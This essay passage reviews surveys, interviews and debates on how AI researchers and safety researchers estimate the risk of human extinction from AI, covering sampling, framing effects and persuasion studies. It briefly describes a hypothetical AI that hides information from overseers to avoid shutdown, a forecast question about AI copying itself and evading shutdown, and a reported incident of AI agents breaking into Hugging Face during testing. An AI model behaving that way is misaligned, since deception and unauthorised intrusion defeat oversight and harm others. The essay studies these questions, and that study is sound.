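Of those who replied in 2024, 51 per cent were worried, meaning that they gave at least a 10 per cent chance. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to reply as others (k = 1.5), the true share of worried researchers would be 41 per cent, and if they were twice as likely, it would be 34 per cent. A large minority would still be worried, but the median would fall below 10 per cent even if worried researchers were only slightly more likely to reply.

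In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that k can't be very large, mostly using evidence from the 2023 round. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part, so they had reasons to reply other than worry. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, which suggests that the extinction questions did not drive many away. Some groups who replied less often were also more worried than average. For example, people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to take part but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Grace accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to reply, but thinks there are too few of them to matter much.

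Her best evidence comes from participants who had hardly thought about the subject. Participants rated how much they had considered the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the median for all participants. Interest in the subject is unlikely to be why these people answered the survey.

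This is a good defence of the sample, but it makes the 5 per cent median more puzzling. If people who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines give the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent may just be what a sensible person writes down for something unlikely but serious. The reader of Bensinger's post similarly said that researchers' survey answers might not correspond to anything they believe. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also doubts that most participants do a careful risk analysis before answering.

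### Does asking the question plant the idea?

Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking researchers for a probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. He also objects that some questions required participants to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

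A researcher who had never considered extinction might reason that somebody must take it seriously, or it wouldn't be in the survey, and might also feel that writing "0" would look arrogant. Dietterich's refusal points to a selection effect as well, because each sceptic who declines for his reasons leaves a slightly more worried sample. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents could be declining because of their opinions, but she thinks this is unlikely.

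Grace told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility. In the FAQ, she adds that half of the participants received questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. She also notes that the medians were similar across two types of question about extinction, with four wordings in total. But all four wordings mentioned extinction, so the similar medians can't show what participants would have said if nobody had brought it up.

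In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into categories, with up to three per answer.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
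| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Only 3.4 per cent of the answers, or about 126, mentioned existential risk. Adding alignment and disempowerment brings the share to at most 8.4 per cent, since some answers may belong to more than one of these categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes from the same data that researchers worry mainly about immediate, practical problems. She did most of the sorting and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

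These results are consistent with the 10 per cent median, because a person can think a risk has a 10 per cent chance of happening and still worry more about something else. AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns when it asked about possible harms over the next thirty years. In the 2024 round, 83 per cent of participants thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

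However, a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far worse than a 10 per cent chance of one heart attack, so a researcher who took her own estimate literally would have good reason to name extinction as her greatest worry. One who names something else may think of extinction in the abstract, as Bensinger suggests, or her estimate may have been only a guess. She may also worry most about dangers she feels able to reduce. The two surveys can't distinguish these explanations because they used different samples. An experimenter could ask all participants the open question first, then the probability, and look at what those with high estimates had written.

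Some of the written answers mention the features that the absurdity heuristic relies on. One researcher was worried about what people would do with much simpler systems, not about an AI system going rogue in a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", a reference to the machines in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Another complained that people see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". O'Donovan and colleagues published these as examples and didn't count how many answers mentioned films.

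Researchers' expectations of the technology also seem to matter. About 5 per cent of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. About 95 per cent of those who thought it was inevitable named some other worry. Each participant decided what "artificial general intelligence" meant.

Non-response is at least as serious a problem for this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6 per cent, while Grace puts it at 4 per cent, apparently because they counted different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6 per cent started the survey, 5.3 per cent finished it, and 4.3 per cent were included in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents, so interest in the subject may have influenced who replied more than it did in AI Impacts' survey.

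A more recent poll, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, asked 103 AI researchers about policy. More than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2024, AI Impacts had asked which pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose a slower pace, 34 per cent a faster one, and 29 per cent the current one. Researchers may have changed their minds since then, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face. But even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a narrow majority in the poll could be a minority of AI researchers. People can also support a slowdown because they fear job losses, so the result is weak evidence of their P(doom).

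### What people who work on AI risk say

Surveys of safety researchers are much smaller. In 2020, 75 people who worked on AI safety or strategy estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. In 2021, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran a similar survey and received 44 replies. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, whom they describe as leaders and key thinkers in the field, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The table compares these surveys with AI Impacts' latest survey.

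| Participants | Outcome they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 10% |
| Safety and strategy researchers, 2020 | An existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
| Researchers on long-term AI risk, 2021 | The future is drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% |
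| People attending the summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The other three medians are 0, 20 and 15 percentage points higher than the first, but none of these gaps is a good measure of the difference between the two groups. Depending on which gap they chose, someone could use these surveys to argue either that the groups agree or that they are far apart.

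The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to several of the same organisations, and their results show how much can depend on details. The 2020 question covered every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, including deliberate misuse. The 2021 question left out misuse, so its answers should have been lower if the respondents and their views were alike, but they were much higher.

The mean estimate was 40 per cent in 2021, compared with 23 per cent in 2020, partly because of who replied. About 19 per cent of those who named their employer in 2021 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with 2 per cent in 2020, and the five in 2021 gave a mean estimate of 80 per cent. But leaving them out would lower the 2021 mean only to about 35 per cent, still well above the 2020 mean. Some participants may also have known that the person running the 2021 survey was pessimistic, and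 adjusted their answers to fit.

The answer format might also have contributed. In 2021 respondents could write any number, whereas in 2020 they chose from a list that began at 0.0001 per cent and had 14 options below 10 per cent but only two above 90. Listing so many small numbers suggests that small answers are normal. Someone reading down from the top might also choose a lower number than if the list had begun at 100 per cent.

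Even people who work on AI risk may hold back high estimates. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about answering 65 per cent when they expected respected colleagues to say 10. They had also noticed that they gave lower probabilities when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. They gave their real estimates in the survey, which was apparently anonymous, but other respondents might not have.

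Unlike AI Impacts' question, the summit survey covered all causes, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and stopped at 2100. The first difference should raise the answers and the second should lower them. The time limit could matter a good deal, since the 2020 participants gave a median of 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe at any time but only 5 per cent for one within fifty years. People at the summit also disagreed about the outcome itself. Some would not count disempowerment if human values still shaped the future. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely.

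The surveys also took place at different times. AI Impacts' median rose from 5 to 10 per cent between October 2023 and December 2024, and the summit survey came 14 months later. Machine learning researchers might have given a higher figure by then.

Selection is probably the greatest difficulty. People who attend a summit on existential risk usually already think the risk is serious, and nobody there gave an estimate below 5 per cent. One critic complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented their answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the guests leaned towards one outlook, but thought many had answered before reading the essays. The guests' estimates still varied widely, with half between 14 and 50 per cent and the highest at 95.

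Forecasts of when AI will overtake people are also hard to compare. The median guest expected a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2033, which the summit survey defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. That is nine years before AI Impacts' date for every task, but 65 years before its date for every occupation. The occupation question is closer to the summit survey's wording, since both surveys define a job as automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. But AI Impacts asked about all occupations, and the last tenth might take much longer to automate than the rest.

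### What the wording effects suggest about reasoning

All these medians show what researchers concluded, so differences between question wordings are more informative about how they reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys. For anyone studying heuristics, framing effects are also a result, because when researchers give different answers to questions that should have the same answer, something other than their view of AI must be influencing them.

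One such effect resembles the conjunction fallacy. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances in general, but 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause was humans' inability to control AI systems. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so the narrower question should not have received the higher estimate. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The effect may not have lasted, because in 2024 the mean estimate was 18.3 per cent for the general version of the question and 18.2 per cent for all three versions together.

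AI Impacts also asked a question that bears on linear intuition. Participants estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would, at the same rate, cover the rest in another twenty. When Grace and colleagues extended everyone's progress in this way, the median projection was 19 years to human level. The direct forecasts were longer, at 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. Sixty per cent of participants also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17 per cent said the first half.

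Researchers who had mostly seen progress speed up gave later dates in their direct forecasts than a straight line through their own estimates would suggest. Linear intuition alone would not produce that gap. They may have expected progress to slow, or thought that the last part of the distance would be the hardest. The comparison isn't exact, because the projection is for a typical area, whereas machines can't do every task until the slowest area catches up. Still, it is a reason not to treat a late forecast as a sign of linear thinking.

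All of these effects come from surveys of machine learning researchers. AI Impacts assigned its question wordings at random, but no known survey has done the same with safety researchers, so we can't tell whether they are less sensitive to wording. The summit guests expected artificial general intelligence by 2033 even though the definition was about jobs, which might mean that thinking about jobs doesn't push their forecasts back by decades, although nobody had first asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

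## What researchers say in interviews and recorded debates

Interviewers can ask researchers to explain the conclusions they report in surveys. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Field later drew his nine survey statements from some of these interviews.

### Gates's interviews with machine learning researchers

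According to the project's archive, *Interviews*, 92 of the 97 participants were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine learning conference. The other five came through recommendations. Gates said in a talk at Stanford that the invitations were cold emails and each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Thirty-eight participants were doctoral students. Only two participants described long-term AI safety as their area, so the interviews are almost entirely evidence about machine learning researchers.

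Gates first asked participants whether AI would ever become general enough to replace all current human jobs, and if so when. Gates then presented two arguments about an imaginary AI chief executive. In the first, a company tells the system to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to turn these goals into something a computer can optimise. Gates asked what participants thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In the second, which illustrates instrumental convergence, the system notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves inconvenient information out of a memo that they have to approve.

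Seventy-three participants said at some point that such general AI would arrive. Fifty-five accepted the first argument at some point, and 55 accepted the second. Fifty-eight rejected the first argument at some point, but only 40 of those who responded to it never accepted it, so at least 18 people both accepted and rejected it in the same conversation. Some may have changed their minds after thinking about it, while others may have had no settled opinion.

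Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the first argument had never heard of AI alignment. By a rough calculation, 53 per cent of those who didn't know the term accepted the argument, compared with 64 per cent of those who did. Field suspected that scepticism comes largely from unfamiliarity, but a short explanation persuaded about half of those who didn't know the term, and over a third of those who did remained unpersuaded.

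Participants' specialities seemed to matter more. Only 3 of the 17 people working on interpretability, privacy, robustness and similar subjects never accepted the first argument, compared with 57 per cent of about 20 computer vision researchers. People who study how systems fail may find it easier to believe that future systems will fail. They may also have chosen those subjects because they were already concerned.

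### Which shortcuts the objections resemble

Twenty-one participants maintained throughout that AI this general would never exist. The most common reason for doubt was that people couldn't see current progress leading to it. Among those who rejected the shutdown argument, the most common objections were that developers would not give a system an objective that caused such behaviour, or that humans or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. The table lists some common objections.

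| Objection | Shortcut it resembles | Another possible reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress won't lead to AI this general | Linear intuition | Existing methods lack something important |
| Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of development | Institutional trust | They have solved similar problems before |
| Developers will test systems and add safeguards before release | Institutional trust | The participant knows how companies test software |
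| Humans don't share one another's goals either, and this limits how bad the problem can be | Status quo bias | AI systems will never be much more powerful than people |

Institutional trust seems to be the most common of the four. Gates's team noticed that many researchers thought other people were "on top of this" and expected companies, governments or society to have the necessary rules and safeguards. Most experts in McClain and colleagues' survey had little confidence in companies or regulators, but they may still have trusted engineers.

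The absurdity heuristic is harder to find, perhaps because the interviews' example, an executive who leaves things out of a memo, doesn't sound like something from a film. Participants who thought the question was ridiculous might also have looked for a more respectable objection, since it would be rude to say so to the interviewer.

The counts are only a rough measure of how common each objection was. One person did most of the labelling, and Gates did not check all of it. Gates also skipped some questions when participants seemed unconvinced or frustrated. For example, only 55 people answered a question about working on AI alignment, and 13 of them were potentially interested.

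Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. About 60 per cent of those who had never accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45 per cent of those who had. Respondents weren't asked what the effect was, so some may have become more confident in their objections.

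### What has changed since 2022

Gates's interviews took place months before the release of ChatGPT, and Gates used GPT-3, an earlier language model, as an example of surprising progress. Of the 73 people who expected general AI, 32 per cent thought it would take less than 50 years, 40 per cent said 50 to 200 years, and 18 per cent said longer. Some gave more than one answer, and 28 per cent gave a very wide range.

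Researchers in more recent interviews described much faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. All but two were comfortable discussing an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, as a natural result of that automation. They disagreed about when and how quickly it might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies were.

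The contrast with 2022 probably exaggerates how much opinion has changed. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues looked for researchers who had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects. They found ten of the 25 through other participants and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. Gates, however, had sampled from the whole of two conferences.

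These interviews also show both trust in institutions and distrust of them. Participants raised the possibility of government intervention in seven interviews, and one predicted that if a company kept such a system to itself, "the FBI would raid them". Others expected companies to keep their best research systems private, partly to protect a competitive advantage, and worried that outsiders could not then scrutinise them.

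In 2022, Gates's participants objected that companies would test systems before release, which was mostly a prediction at the time. That claim is easier to check now that companies run such tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of them. Someone who raises the objection today needs to explain how developers will test dangerous abilities safely. Those who have never considered that question may be relying on habit, while others may know of precautions that would have prevented the attack.

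### What safety researchers say

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. All 17 already accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk. The interviewer approached some staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but none took part, so the most pessimistic part of the field is largely missing.

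Even this group disagreed about the standard case for AI risk. Seven participants accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily doubt it, because not every interview covered every subject. Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected it, said that language models usually understand what people mean from a few words, whereas the older arguments were about systems that took every instruction literally. He thought a takeover was possible only if a human asked for one. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power.

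Some participants also used shortcuts openly. Richard Ngo observed that AI systems do very well on short tasks and worse on longer ones, and described what would happen "if you just extrapolate that". Adam Gleave argued that a thousand copies of an AI system as capable as he is could do serious damage, since the team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably had no more than a hundred people. David Krueger compared AI with climate change, where decades of scientific agreement have not produced effective collective action. He was using past failures to predict future ones, and an optimist might reason the same way from past successes.

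Daniel Filan recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo because that was the latest breakthrough. He suspected that they now expected it to resemble a language model for the same reason. This would be an availability effect, which could affect machine learning researchers just as easily.

The interviewer often had to press participants for a concrete story of how a catastrophe might happen, and four leaned strongly towards the view that events would be too complicated for any simple story. Those four, at least, don't seem to have reached their conclusions through a single vivid scenario. Participants said the community's mistakes included relying too much on theoretical arguments, having too little contact with outsiders and not thinking independently enough. The last two support the concern that safety researchers copy one another's estimates. However,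 the interviewer had asked everyone to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to others, so the interviews can't show how much they normally defer.

The two sets of interviews can't show which group uses more shortcuts. Gates gave participants an argument and recorded their objections, while the safety researchers had to explain how a danger they already believed in might come about. These different tasks gave sceptics more opportunity to sound dismissive and safety researchers more opportunity to sound speculative.

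Some earlier interviews avoid part of this problem because the participants knew the safety arguments but were optimistic. AI Impacts spoke to four researchers who thought AI safety would be solved "by default". According to the Alignment Newsletter, whose author was one of the four, they found the traditional arguments for AI risk relatively unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in progress were relatively unlikely. An interviewer noticed that much of the optimists' reasoning did not depend on technical knowledge of safety problems, although most of them were technical researchers. They may have relied on trust as much as anyone else when judging how companies and governments behave.

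### Extracting arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, compared the reasoning of people on opposite sides. They used transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026. For each guest who discussed the effects of AI, language models summarised what the guest had said, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises supporting each one. Two models worked separately at each stage, and a third compared their results and produced the final version.

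The models sorted the premises into five types.

- A factual premise describes the present or the past, such as "no complex software has stayed free of bugs".
- A forecast predicts something, such as "AI will improve gradually".
- A causal premise links a cause to an effect, such as "testing prevents accidents".
- An evaluative premise judges whether something is good or bad.
- A definitional premise fixes what a word means.

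When an argument had a gap, the models added the premise that seemed to be missing and labelled it implicit. About three quarters of the conclusions had at least one implicit premise.

Two doctoral students checked this stage using 30 of the summaries. They first extracted the arguments themselves, then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one of them was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of premises, and they found arguments the models had missed. After Koçak and colleagues updated the system, both students accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. This is reassuring, but the students worked from summaries written by models, and the second check used the same 30 summaries as the first. They also did not check the later stages, in which the models compared speakers.

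The models identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after removing those in which both came from the same person. The models classified 82 per cent of the remaining pairs as conclusions that nobody could consistently hold together.

The models then identified the premises each pair disagreed on. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement. For example, two people may disagree about whether regulators will have time to act only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The table compares the types of root disagreement with the types of premise the speakers used.

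| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Causes and forecasts made up about two thirds of the root disagreements but only about two fifths of the premises. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will become and what will follow from it. They mostly agreed that extinction would be bad, and seldom contradicted each other about the present. Koçak and colleagues note that an adversarial collaboration, in which opposing experts debated for months, reached a similar conclusion.

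The method may partly explain the low share for facts. Two speakers can only contradict each other about a fact if both mention it, and people drawing on the whole history of technology will often mention different facts. If an optimist remembers alarms that proved false and a pessimist remembers accidents that nobody expected, both could be correct. The models would then detect no factual disagreement, even though availability might have shaped what each speaker remembered.

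The percentages are also less precise than they would be if the thousands of pairs were independent, because each conclusion appears in about a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly resampling the conclusions. The excess of causal disagreements is 11.5 percentage points in the table, and their 95 per cent interval for it runs from 6.4 to 16.9. The uncertainty may be larger still, since one guest can supply several related conclusions.

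Most of the four shortcuts would appear in causal claims and forecasts. Linear intuition would affect a forecast of progress, and institutional trust would affect a belief that regulators can prevent accidents. But careful people would also disagree most about these subjects, because nobody can yet observe the answer. We would therefore expect this pattern whether or not the speakers were using shortcuts.

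### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues use Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy as an example. LeCun concludes that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence for ever is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine.

LeCun says that an AI system trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever and will work like a spam filter. He also says that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology, and that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy says that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. He argues that AI systems will keep improving and start to modify themselves,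 and that no proof of their safety can be completely certain. He also says that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

The models identified three root disagreements.

| Question | Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | Forecast | Yes, superintelligence will emerge gradually | No, systems will keep improving and modify themselves |
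| Could many well-behaved AI systems make a disaster recoverable? | Causal | Yes | No, there is no second chance |
| Does the history of countermeasures apply here? | Factual | Yes, they have always emerged | No, earlier failures were recoverable |

LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions don't strictly contradict each other. Engineers can manage the risk of a bridge collapsing, even though nobody can guarantee that it never will. If a superintelligent system had a 0.01 per cent chance of escaping control each year, the chance of an escape within a century would be about 1 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about 63 per cent. Yampolskiy would be right in both cases that nobody could guarantee safety, but at the lower rate LeCun would have a much better case for calling the risk manageable. The dispute therefore depends on how large the yearly chance is and whether people could recover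 from a failure. Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion doesn't settle either question.

Either speaker could be using a shortcut. LeCun's claim about countermeasures might come from expecting things to go on as they always have, and his belief in gradual progress might come from linear intuition. But exponential growth can be gradual too, and he may have technical reasons for expecting no sudden jump. Yampolskiy's comparison might be a judgement by resemblance, since the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion but no known law rules out bug-free software. He also assumes that because no complex software has stayed free of bugs, none will. Both he and LeCun, in his argument about countermeasures, predict the future from the past, so someone who accuses only one of them of status quo bias would need to explain the difference.

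Yampolskiy did not state the premise about past software. Language models added it because his argument seemed to need it. The argument may well need it, but it would be unfair to accuse him of using a shortcut because of a sentence that a language model wrote for him.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers give the arguments they do, and warn that what people say in public may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions. Suppose one podcast guest found AI takeover ridiculous and later read about the history of countermeasures, which gave him a convenient reply, while another guest was worried until she studied that history. Both might mention only the countermeasures, and a reader of the transcripts could not tell whose opinion they had changed.

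The method could also hide a mental shortcut by making an argument look more complete than it was. It assumes that speakers intend their arguments to be coherent, so the models fill in missing premises. If a guest says only that the whole idea is silly, a model might add reasonable premises that the guest never gave.

An interviewer could learn more by asking guests to imagine that one of their premises was false. If LeCun would be no more worried after learning that countermeasures often come too late, his premise that they come in time was probably not what convinced him. He might have other good reasons. In the models' analysis, his argument had three independent routes to its conclusion, so the interviewer would have to question all three, and LeCun could still only predict how his opinion would change.

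The setting may influence what people say. Podcast guests know they have a large audience, and some have companies or books to promote. Gates's participants and those in the 2025 interviews could speak anonymously, so they had less reason to protect their reputations. They may still have wanted to seem reasonable to an interviewer who was plainly interested in AI risk.

Lex Fridman's guests are also a poor sample of either group of researchers. They are mostly well known, and those who discuss AI include the investor Ray Dalio and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Koçak and colleagues compare optimists with pessimists, not machine learning researchers with safety researchers. Repeating the analysis with the guests sorted by occupation would still leave out nearly everyone who submits papers to NeurIPS.

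## Tests of whether argument and reading change views

Researchers can test whether a better argument would change people's minds by asking for their opinion, having them study the other side's case, and asking again. Transcripts can't show this, because they record only the reasons people give. Suppose a machine learning researcher dismisses AI takeover because it reminds her of a film, or because she has never come across the full argument (Field's explanation for much of the scepticism he found). Her estimate of the risk should rise after she studies the argument carefully. Someone who worries because of one vivid story should worry less after a few hours with a well-informed sceptic.

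Unchanged opinions are harder to interpret, partly because participants may have spent too little time on the material. Studies so far have given them between five minutes and several weeks.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate various risks to humanity and try to persuade one another. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

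The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 169 participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, so the results don't show which group to trust.

Some readers blamed the format for the lack of agreement. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Other readers thought the specialists had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

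### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested these complaints in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament, and 11 concerned people whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's position.

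Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The other two came from the tournament's specialists, who included graduate students in synthetic biology as well as AI researchers. The concerned group were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The project therefore did not compare machine learning researchers with safety researchers.

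Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the most worried sceptic gave a lower figure than the least worried member of the concerned group. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. In odds, the concerned group's median was 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end.

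Little of this movement came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they were reacting to the attention AI had started to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

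Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, the concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that many things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The sceptics reported the concerned group's arguments that alignment is difficult and that competition discourages caution. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one omission, the argument that humanity's survival also requires many things to go right, but only one concerned participant seems to have made that point. Someone can also list an argument accurately without thinking hard about whether it is true.

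### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasts, nearly all about events before 2030. The table gives each group's median estimates of the chance that an event will happen and of the chance of existential catastrophe if it does.

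| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Experts expect a technology capable of causing extinction | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
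| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |

Few of the questions would reduce the groups' disagreement more than the one about copying and shutdown. If testers found such a system, the median sceptic's estimate would rise about tenfold. If they didn't, the concerned group would be slightly less worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

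Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's estimate now has to equal the average of what she expects to think later, weighted by how likely each outcome is. It follows that

P(event) ≤ P(catastrophe) ÷ P(catastrophe | event)

A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can therefore give at most a 10 per cent chance to any event that would raise it to 1 per cent. If she thought such an event more likely, her estimate should already be higher. No single question about the next few years could be expected to change her estimate much.

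The sceptics typically said that theory alone did not persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would. The reader of Bensinger's post said much the same about many machine learning researchers. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly met that standard, although breaking into a company is different from an AI copying itself and evading shutdown. No known follow-up has asked the 22 participants whether the attack changed their estimates.

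For the median person in both groups, the answers to several popular questions had no value as a guide to the risk. These included whether American economic growth would average more than 4 per cent a year until 2030 and whether governments would require tests before release.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on longer-term questions. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 per cent that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned gave 88 per cent. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent.

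Some of the disagreement is therefore about timing. If a sceptic spread her 30 per cent probability evenly over a thousand years, only about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100. The groups' median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 and 2450.

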